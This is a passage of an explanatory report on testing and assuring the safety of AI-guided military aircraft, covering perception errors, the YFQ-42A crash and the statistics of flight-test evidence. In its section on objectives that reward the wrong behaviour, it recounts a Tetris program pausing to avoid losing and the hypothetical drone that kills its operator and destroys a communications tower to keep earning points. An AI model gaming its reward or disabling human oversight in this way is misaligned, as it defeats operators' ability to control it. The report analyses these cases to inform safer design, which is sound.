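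*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links this kind of deviation to the hazard of running off the side of the runway. Its example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. If its nose points 10 degrees off the runway direction, such an aircraft moves sideways at about 2.2 metres a second. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres a second used in several TaxiNet studies, it would move sideways at about 0.9 metres a second, which leaves more than twice as long to notice the deviation.

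Poor image quality can also cause guidance errors. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. After 100 metres of taxiing, the likelihood that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90 per cent.

Each error a network makes changes the next image it receives, so its error rate on single images does not show where the aircraft will end up. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore models the whole loop as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five bands of distance from the centreline and three of direction, plus an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off the centreline.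 Analysts can then calculate the probability of reaching the error state.

The estimated probability of repeated misreadings depends on what the model's states include. If they leave out the lighting, the model treats each misreading as independent. For a network that misreads 1 image in 10, the probability of ten misreadings in a row would then be 1 in 10 billion. But if all the misreadings come from afternoons when a shadow stays in view, ten in a row are about as likely as one.

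### Objectives that reward the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward formula, which may not match what the designers wanted. In the AlphaDogfight entry, the reward for a step spent aiming at the opponent could exceed the penalty for flying dangerously low. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a simpler example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023). A program learning to play Tetris paused the game before the last brick fell, which kept it from ever losing.

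The best-known story about a badly designed reward in a military aircraft describes something that never happened. In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone. Hamilton said the drone then killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". He said that after the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

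After the society published Hamilton's remarks, including "we were training it in simulation", press reports treated the simulation as one the Air Force had run. The War Zone presented it as an Air Force test and later added a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society put on its website on 2 June. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", and an Air Force spokesperson also denied that it had run such simulations. Full Fact could not establish where outside the military the idea came from.

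The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained system has done, but it does illustrate a problem with rewards. Suppose each destroyed site earns 10 points, the drone finds ten sites and the operator forbids three of them. Obeying earns 70 points and destroying everything earns 100, so the drone can gain 30 points by bypassing the operator. A penalty for killing the operator removes only one way of earning those points, so in the story the drone next attacks the communication tower. A better fix would award no points for a forbidden site, even if the order forbidding it never reached the drone.

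The killing itself is harder to explain, because it would help the drone only if the drone may fire whenever nobody forbids it. If nothing enforced the operator's orders, the drone could attack the forbidden sites anyway. If each strike needed the operator's explicit approval, killing the operator would prevent the drone from earning any more reward. In a real system, the rule for what to do when the operator doesn't answer would matter as much as the reward.

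The agent would also have to discover the trick by trial and error, so the simulator would have had to include an operator whom the drone could attack and whose orders would stop after the attack. Scharre said that surprising behaviour in such agents rarely comes from a higher-level understanding that leads them to turn on a controller. More often they take directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system".

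Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that events could have happened as Hamilton described and said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like this. The second claim seems too confident as a general rule. Reviewers can reject a reward that looks wrong on paper, but the Tetris reward probably looked fine until the program exploited the pause button.

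Simulation is a better place to look for tricks that earn an agent reward, because testers can score each run on measures not used in training, such as height above the ground or the number of orders disobeyed. They can then study the runs where the agent earned a high reward but did badly on those measures. Testers cannot use a simulator to find a trick that depends on something it omits, such as a communications tower.

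### Deliberate deception of sensors

An enemy may be able to interfere with the signals that guidance software relies on. Jamming drowns out a radio signal and usually leaves the aircraft without data, a loss that software can recognise. Spoofing substitutes a false signal, and an enemy can also alter what a camera records. Both produce data that is wrong but plausible, so the result resembles a confident perception error, except that the enemy has chosen it.

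The clearest public evidence concerns jamming. Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jammers on the front lines in Ukraine have made drones veer off course or fall from the sky, and that many American models have been unable to perform. Shield AI's V-BAT, a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically, passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. Those tests do not show how it would respond to false signals, and an opponent can change its methods after any test.

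Deception also makes average failure rates less useful. The best retrained version of TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs, averaged over randomly chosen conditions. An opponent who could deliberately create the conditions that cause failures would make them far more frequent. Fremont and colleagues found failures using ordinary light, weather and runway markings, without altering any pixels, so an opponent might not need sophisticated methods.

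Before deployment, a test team can block or falsify each sensor's data in a laboratory and on a closed range, and check that the aircraft detects the problem and responds safely. People other than the designers should choose the false data, because designers tend to test for attacks they already prepared for.

### Several agents in the same sky

Aircraft that fly safely alone can be dangerous together, because each one reacts to the others. If two jets meet head-on and both turn right, they move apart, but if one turns left instead, they move to the same side. Two copies of an agent trained together may learn to turn the same way. Agents from different companies, such as those on the two CCA types, may not, even though they share an interface standard.

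Small errors can also grow along a formation. Suppose each jet follows the one ahead and sways 20 per cent further. A 10-metre sway by the leader becomes 12 metres for the first follower and almost 25 metres for the fifth. A test with two aircraft would show only the 12-metre sway.

There is little public evidence of how AI guidance goes wrong in military jets. Kabakcı's *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile* (2026) reports that, according to the Turkish manufacturer Baykar, two of its KIZILELMA uncrewed fighters flew in autonomous close formation in December 2025. This is the company's own account of a success and gives no information about errors along the way. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) mentions US Navy tests in which uncrewed boats collided, but does not give the cause.

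The same report describes a midair near miss in July 2025, when Shield AI was testing software meant to let a V-BAT drone detect and avoid other aircraft. Two employees and the young son of one of them flew near the drone in a Cessna. According to two people with knowledge of the incident, the drone failed to detect the Cessna, and the people in it had to steer away. The fault was in detection, not in how the two aircraft responded to each other. If the other aircraft had been a drone with the same weakness, neither would have turned away.

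Simulations can expose many of these problems if they mix software suppliers and versions, use full-sized formations and delay some of the messages between aircraft. Simulations that use only identical copies of one agent will miss clashes between agents that follow different conventions.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, and the company paused flight tests, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The jet was a total loss. "This is exactly why we test," Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in a statement that Breaking Defense quoted.

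The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the crash together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (21 May 2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and the technical authorities endorsed the changes. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* quotes a company spokesman as saying that flights resumed on 20 May.

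In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander says the fault was in a new autopilot designed for the CCA prototype. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The new one had made only about 43 flights, and it has to handle sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. It does this by limiting commands and adjusting the limits as speed changes, which Alexander called "really complicated".

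Trimble calls it a "non-linear inversion autopilot". This kind of autopilot generally starts from the desired motion and uses equations describing the aircraft to work out the control movements that should produce it. Those equations depend on the aircraft's weight, because a heavier aircraft needs more lift for the same turn, and on its centre of gravity, which affects how much leverage the control surfaces have.

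The company and the Air Force have not publicly explained how the miscalculation arose, how large it was or how it brought the jet down. The error could have come from a wrong input, a wrong formula or something else. No full mishap report appears to be public. Reports on other uncrewed aircraft can be much more detailed. After an MQ-9A, a remotely piloted drone, was lost in August 2025, a U.S. Air Force accident board described the crew's attempts to restart the engine and their forced landing, and traced the loss to chafed electrical wiring. Outsiders can use that report to check whether the board's conclusion follows from the facts.

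Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the response to the crash supported a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. This makes sense, since the crash hurt nobody and led to a correction before the type entered service. Outsiders cannot judge whether the review found everything that contributed. The programme moved on quickly, and the production order came in June. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported in December that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in a test.

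### What counts as an AI failure

The autopilot that failed was part of the YFQ-42A's flight autonomy, not its mission autonomy. In their public explanations, General Atomics and the Air Force did not blame the AI pilot or describe the autopilot as learned. The crash counts as an AI failure if the term covers any failure of software that flies an aircraft without a pilot, but there is no public evidence that a learned component contributed to the loss.

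The narrow definition is useful for finding out whether training produced bad behaviour. People on the ground or in nearby aircraft are better served by the wide definition, because a crash is just as dangerous whichever layer causes it. The layers also depend on each other. Even a learned AI pilot that has always chosen manoeuvres well needs an autopilot that can carry them out. If it commands a turn that the autopilot handles badly, investigators may reasonably blame both.

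Public databases can blur the distinction between crashes of products that use AI and crashes caused by AI. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classifies crashes of Anduril's Altius drones as an AI hazard, partly on the grounds that autonomous weapons "by definition involve AI for navigation and targeting". This may be true of the product, but it does not establish that AI caused the crashes. According to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, an Air Force test summary recorded that one Altius nosedived 8,000 feet after its release from an aircraft and that another spiralled to the ground. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also reports an earlier crash of the company's uncrewed helicopter, the Ghost X.

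| Aircraft | Date | Loss | Cause made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X | January 2025 | Fell to the ground during US Army training in Germany | None found |
| Two Altius drones | November 2025 | Crashed in separate tests in the United States | None found |
| V-BAT | 18 months to June 2026 | More than 50 of about 200 drones in Shield AI's own fleet destroyed in testing or training | Mostly none |
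| YFQ-42A | April 2026 | Crashed after take-off | Autopilot miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity |

The V-BAT figures come from two people who spoke to Reuters. Shield AI did not comment on the figures, but said its customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone. A former product manager alleged in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports. Shield AI says it believes his claims lack merit.

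Without knowing the causes, nobody outside these companies can tell which crashes were failures of learned software, ordinary software, hardware or handling. The missing information could matter for larger aircraft. Shield AI is now marketing the X-BAT, a jet costing about $30 million that would fly alongside crewed fighters, and an April 2025 company presentation indicates that the jet will use the V-BAT's flight controls.

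## What flight tests of AI pilots have measured

Most of the public evidence about AI pilots comes from tests that went well. Air forces and manufacturers announce the number of flights and what the aircraft did, and often add that the flights showed the AI was safe or trustworthy. But they usually measured only whether the agent completed its task, whether it obeyed the flight-safety rules, or how hard the human pilots had to work.

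### From simulation to an empty cockpit

Test teams usually fly an agent in simulation first, then run it on the real flight computer on the ground, then have it fly an aircraft with a safety pilot on board, and finally one with nobody on board.

Teams find most bad tactics, such as diving into the ground, in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Shield AI says its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day. A simulator can pause while the agent calculates its next command, but a real aircraft keeps flying. An agent that sends 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds to calculate each one, so it falls behind if the flight computer needs 30.

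Engineers can discover this on the ground through hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real computer to a simulated aircraft. These tests also expose mismatched connections, such as one program sending height in feet to another that works in metres.

Flight tests expose an AI pilot to real turbulence, real sensor noise and an airframe that responds a little differently from its simulation model. They also let pilots on board judge how the agent's flying feels. But with a safety pilot on board, the team can have takeoffs and landings flown by hand, and may never learn what happens when nobody can take over. On an uncrewed jet, the team depends on a radio link, a remote pilot and software that must make the aircraft safe if the link fails.

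AFRL (2023) reports that before machine-learning agents flew the XQ-58A on 25 July 2023, they went through millions of hours of simulation, 10 sorties on the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58A, and ground tests. The X-62A sorties could not replace the hardware-in-the-loop tests because the two jets have different equipment and handle differently.

DARPA had planned to fly its dogfighting agents on small uncrewed aircraft before full-size ones, but went straight to the X-62A. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager says this saved a year or more.

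### Five wins in a simulator

The AlphaDogfight Trials ended in August 2020. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena around an open-source model of the F-16, and eight teams entered agents. In the final, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Heron's agent then won all five fights against an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the weapons instructor course. The fights began from neutral positions at various altitudes.

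The contest measured how precisely each side could fly and aim. Holding the opponent in the scoring cone did damage automatically, so neither side had to decide when to fire. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's perfect information was unrealistic. Banger saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset and felt no g-forces.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the simulation also left out two training rules. In training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on attacks. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said both sides broke these limits "routinely". The agent won mainly by attacking in the first head-on passes. Banger said that pilots who train under the rules form habits, and that the agent could exploit his habits.

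The rules would not apply in a real war, so the tactic may be a good one. But the result does not support letting the same agent fly near people in peacetime.

In earlier trials, Heron's agents also went below the minimum height in almost half of defensive situations, and the company made fixing this its priority for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger led the agent down towards the minimum height to exploit this weakness, but the agent stayed above it. This is encouraging, but it is only one fight, and the public accounts give no failure rate for the final version.

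The 5–0 score does not distinguish good agents from better ones. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, although Heron's agent had easily beaten Lockheed Martin's.

Javorsek said he would consider the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions, because that was a first step towards trust. Banger said he could not claim to distrust its fine control of the aircraft. Both statements are about the agent's skill, and neither is evidence about collisions or unfamiliar situations.

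### Dogfights in a real F-16

In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (AFRL, 2023) divides the work between an AFRL project and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The ACE agents came from four developers and used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying what they were.

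During 2023 the opponents became real F-16s with pilots on board. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the fullest official figures:

| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Test flights | 21 |
| Changes to flight-critical software | More than 100,000 lines |
| Closest distance in the dogfights | 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles an hour |
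| Safety pilot's use of the switch that disengages the AI | None during the dogfights |

The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

Shield AI, one of the developers, says the criteria for stopping a fight included dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The closest published distance was 2,000 feet. This is evidence that an agent can follow a separation rule in a real aircraft. It is also a clear advance on AlphaDogfight, where the simulation had no such rule.

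The fact that the pilot did not use the switch is weaker evidence, because Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and the X-62A's automatic safety trips could also disengage the agent. The published figures do not include how often that happened.

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been rated low risk. He credited the safety trips and described the agents as "completely unproven robots". His account supports the conclusion that a well-protected aircraft can carry an unproven agent safely. This is narrower than Kohler's claim that the flights proved machine learning can be used safely in aerospace.

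Live flight revealed a problem that the earlier stages had missed. Shield AI says pilots thought its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to the distance remaining. Engineers built this rule into the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, but gives no figures.

Before considering an agent ready for live flight, Shield AI also expected it to win more than 90 per cent of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. These percentages were requirements rather than flight results, and public accounts of the live dogfights include neither a score nor the number of fights.

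The 21 flights are also hard to interpret because the software changed so much, by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. An AFRL official said the safety trips let the laboratory's team update its agents and fly them again within hours. Quick changes help fix faults, but they mean that no single version of the software flew all 21 flights. Each change could also introduce a fault that earlier flights could not have revealed.

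ACE separately tried to measure how much pilots trusted the agent. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses while an agent handled the dogfight and they managed the wider battle. DARPA said the readings gave "clues" to whether a pilot trusted the agent, but its announcement included no results. Such readings are indirect, since hard manoeuvring can also change a pilot's heart rate, and even accurate ones would not show whether the agent was reliable.

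On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His willingness to fly in it showed confidence in the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot, but the flight was a demonstration and added no measurements.

### Missile evasion and live sensors

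A year later, the X-62A tests still did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Later tests have covered some of these.

In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin ran a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents tried to evade missiles. Its main aim was to find out whether agents trained in simplified simulations would behave the same way in a real jet. The simulations varied their conditions at random, in the hope that conditions in the real jet would fall within the range the agents had already encountered.

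According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin started with dozens of agents and moved the best into increasingly realistic simulators. At least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six live flights in the autumn. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". A run ended when the agent dodged the simulated missile, was hit or went outside the safety limits. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

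The crews expected most of the manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling. In one run, however, the agent banked right to turn left and pushed the nose away from the direction of bank, producing negative g that lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been effective, but it surprised the crew. A pilot flying close to an uncrewed jet would have the same difficulty predicting it.

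The participants all agreed that the agents' behaviour had carried over from simulation to flight, and Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust". The participants told Aerospace America that they were not testing whether the agents could avoid every missile, because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

The company tested software that monitored how closely the agents matched their simulated performance, but its announcement gives no measurements from that software. The public accounts also omit how many simulated missiles hit and how many runs ended at a safety limit.

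Without those figures, outsiders cannot check another of the company's claims. OJ Sanchez, who heads its Skunk Works research arm, told reporters that the aircraft had responded to the simulated missile "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive" (Defense One, 2026).

In the next project, Have Heat, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the target while the agent flew. In Have Heat, the AI locked on by itself using a live infrared sensor, so the tests covered perception as well as flying.

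Lockheed Martin said the tests showed that its AI could do this "reliably". The report gives the number of intercepts, 27, but not the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a reliability figure. It also does not describe the weather, which matters because cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, or how hard the T-38 tried to escape.

### AI agents on other fighters

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a VENOM F-16, a converted standard fighter, unlike the one-off X-62A. DARPA said the pilot's switch between human and AI control ensured a "safe, reliable environment" for experiments, which is a claim about the pilot and the switch rather than the agent. The announcement doesn't state how many flights took place, what tasks the agent performed or how often the pilot took over. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager,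 was more cautious about the agents, saying that "many hard questions remain" about their performance and trustworthiness in combat.

Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur agent on a Gripen E in Sweden, in three flights between late May and early June 2025. With a safety pilot on board, the agent manoeuvred the fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range. In the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Three flights are enough to show only that the agent could be installed and could fly the aircraft, though the companies announced them as a milestone.

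### The XQ-58A and teams of aircraft

The XQ-58A's three-hour flight in July 2023 covered standard flying tasks, navigation and the safety guardrails, according to King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*. Colonel Tucker Hamilton said it "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". One flight can test the guardrails only in the situations the team tries, so they could still miss other kinds of bad command. The STPA study of the same project had found dozens of problems that the normal reviews missed.

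On 22 August 2023, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew the jet against simulated opponents. The sensors and weapons were also simulated, so the flight tested whether the agents could control a real aircraft, but not whether they could find a real enemy.

In Aerospace America (2026), Major Trent McMullen says his team's tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida have since moved from basic navigation to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. The agents ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning. The team then flew a two-against-two scenario in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58As.

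The two-against-two test was mainly meant to study how much work it was for human pilots to fly one aircraft while directing others, and how well they kept track of what was happening. The team made recommendations for cockpit displays, including how to show what the autonomy was about to do. McMullen gave no workload scores or error counts, so outsiders cannot tell how close the pilots came to being overloaded.

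Other officials regard the problem as unsolved. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey says in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) that operators in general already face a "literally overwhelming" load, and that the Air Force still has to make the information from uncrewed jets simple enough to use in combat.

McMullen's team also required agents to ask permission before taking a simulated shot. Testers could score compliance directly by counting requests and unauthorised shots, but he did not give a count. He said that creating agents had been easier than connecting them to older hardware and data links, and that building trust would require ways to ask an agent after a mission why it acted as it did.

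A US Navy test of teamwork simulated more of the scenario. On 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A target drones off California. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a virtual F/A-18 that ordered the drones to defend patrol areas against two simulated aircraft. The drones responded as ordered. The announcement says that using such stand-in aircraft ensures "the system can handle real-world conditions", but the leader and both opponents existed only in software, and the drones had no crewed aircraft to avoid.

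### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft flights

Mission autonomy software first flew on the CCA prototypes in February 2026. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A had by then flown semi-autonomously more than once with Collins software.

The YFQ-44A's first mission autonomy flight, also in February, allowed a useful comparison between two mission software systems. Aerospace America reports that the flight autonomy took the jet to the test area and handed control to Hivemind, which worked through a set of test cards. Anduril's own mission software then took over and ran the same cards.

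Flying both programs on the same aircraft in one sortie removes many differences that would make a comparison unfair. Anduril used the flight to demonstrate that the jet could accept software from different suppliers. The company's account does not cover how accurately each program flew the test cards or whether either broke a limit.

A YFQ-44A exercise in July 2026 was mostly about servicing, loading and relaunching the aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the Air Force's operational test centre observed and collected data. The centre's involvement matters because, unlike the manufacturers, it does not sell the aircraft.

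In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight showed that a fighter pilot could send orders to one uncrewed jet and have it act on them. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* quotes General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, saying that the flight "shows the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming". To show an advantage in combat, the Air Force would need to compare results with and without the uncrewed jet, and it has not published such a comparison.

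Later that month, several CCAs flew together for the first time. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind enabled them to fly in formation and practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October and reports that Shield AI did not specify the number or types of aircraft. The most useful safety measurements would be the planned spacing, the closest distance between aircraft and the size of any sway along the formation.

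The largest test so far is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida involving many kinds of aircraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As had flown there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles away. They thought crewed aircraft must have escorted the drones because of the restrictions on uncrewed flights in American airspace.

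Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the jets for service, said in September that the exercise would help build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". He also wanted to learn whether the radio and the button for assigning a target worked properly. As of early December, the Air Force had not released results on any of these.

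## Why good test results do not establish safety

An AI pilot that has flown dozens of missions without an accident may well be safe, but the flights alone cannot show it. The argument goes like this:

1. A safety claim concerns rare events, such as one loss in 100,000 flight hours.
2. Flight tests are few compared with the number needed to measure events that rare.
3. The tests cover conditions that someone chose, and conditions in service may differ.
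4. The software changes between tests, so the results do not all describe the same system.

Successful tests alone cannot show that an AI guidance system is safe. People who accept this still disagree about how much other evidence, such as simulation, can add.

### The rule of three

Suppose an aircraft has the same probability p of crashing on every flight, and the outcome of one flight does not affect the next. The probability of n flights without a crash is

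(1 − p)^n

To find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

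The same rule applies to flight hours. To show that an aircraft has fewer than one loss per 100,000 hours, an air force needs about 300,000 hours without a loss. A hypothetical fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year, would take ten years to reach that total. If one aircraft were lost during that time, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours, or nearly 16 years.

| Claimed loss rate | Loss-free hours needed | Time for 150 aircraft |
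|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

The 500 aircraft that the US Air Force wants by 2032 would collect the hours in only three years if each flew 200 hours a year. But the Air Force would collect this evidence in service, after it had accepted the risk.

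### Chosen conditions and changing software

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Suppose a jet lands 1,000 times without an accident, 990 times on a dry runway and 10 times in snow. The upper limit on the accident rate is 0.3 per cent for all landings together. Ten snow landings are too few for the 3/n shortcut, and the exact limit for them is 26 per cent. That limit is more relevant to a squadron moving to the Arctic.

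Test teams begin in clear weather over an empty range, for good reasons, so their test record looks better than it would in harder conditions.

If a wing withstands the load of a 9 g turn, engineers can infer that it should also withstand 5 g without a separate test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this kind of reasoning needs a measurable stress and a smooth response to it, and software usually has neither. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental testing office (DTE&A) similarly says that small changes in input often cause chaotic changes in machine learning systems, and that no underlying theory lets testers interpolate between the points they tried.

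A network may behave similarly in similar situations most of the time, but testers cannot tell in advance where it will stop doing so. TaxiNet, a prototype for steering aircraft on runways, performed very well at noon and badly two hours later because of a shadow.

The software under test also keeps changing. After the YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, General Atomics added mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). The company changed the jet's software again after the April crash (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*).

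Strictly, every change to the system restarts the count of loss-free hours. Engineers can often justify keeping some of the old evidence, for example after changing a display that is not connected to the flight controls. This is harder after retraining a network, because retraining can alter its response to any input. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

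If the hypothetical fleet of 150 aircraft received new software every six months, each version would fly only 15,000 hours. If no aircraft were lost, those hours would support a claim of fewer than one loss per 5,000 hours, which is twenty times weaker than a claim of fewer than one per 100,000. DTE&A calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past" and wants testing to continue after fielding. Continued testing would help find new faults, but hours flown on other versions would not lengthen any one version's record.

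### What 43 flights can show

The same kind of calculation is possible for a real aircraft, the YFQ-42A. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble that its new autopilot had made "like 43 flights". One of them ended in the April crash.

One loss in 43 flights is 2.3 per cent, but with so few flights the true rate could be very different. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate at which one or more losses in 43 flights would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

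1 − (1 − p)^43 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.06 per cent

The upper end is the rate at which no more than one loss would have the same probability:

(1 − p)^43 + 43p(1 − p)^42 = 0.025, so p ≈ 12 per cent

The interval therefore runs from about one loss in 1,700 flights to one in 8.

Alexander's count of 43 flights was approximate, and because he spoke after flying had resumed, it may include flights made after the crash. This makes little difference to the result, since the upper limit would be 15 per cent for 35 flights and 11 per cent for 50. The total is certainly higher now, since Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported a missile test on 1 December.

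A more important limitation is that General Atomics has corrected the software since the crash. The interval describes the old version, or a mixture of old and new if the 43 flights include any made after the correction. The corrected version may be much safer, but its record began with the first flight in May.

The 43 flights could provide much stronger evidence against safety than for it. If the true rate had been one loss in 100,000 flights, the chance of a crash within 43 flights would have been about 1 in 2,300. The crash is strong evidence that the version that crashed was far less safe than that. But even if all 43 flights had gone well, the loss rate could still have been as high as one in 15 flights.

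The company's standard autopilot has a much longer record, with close to 700,000 sorties averaging about 13 hours each. Alexander did not say how many ended in a loss. Even if none did, the resulting upper limit on the loss rate, about one in 230,000 sorties, would apply only to that autopilot in the gentle flying that long-endurance drones do.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that a good record for one product is evidence about another only if the two are similar enough, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software. They ask, for instance, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system.

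A developer's record of good products also gives less assurance than it might seem to. Suppose a company has built eight autopilots and all eight proved reliable enough. Starting with no opinion about the company's methods, the expected probability of success for the ninth is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) = 9/10

This leaves a one in ten chance that the next autopilot will fall short. The calculation also assumes that the ninth autopilot is no harder to build than the first eight, which is probably too optimistic when the company moves from surveillance drones to fighters.

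### Two classic papers on the limits of testing

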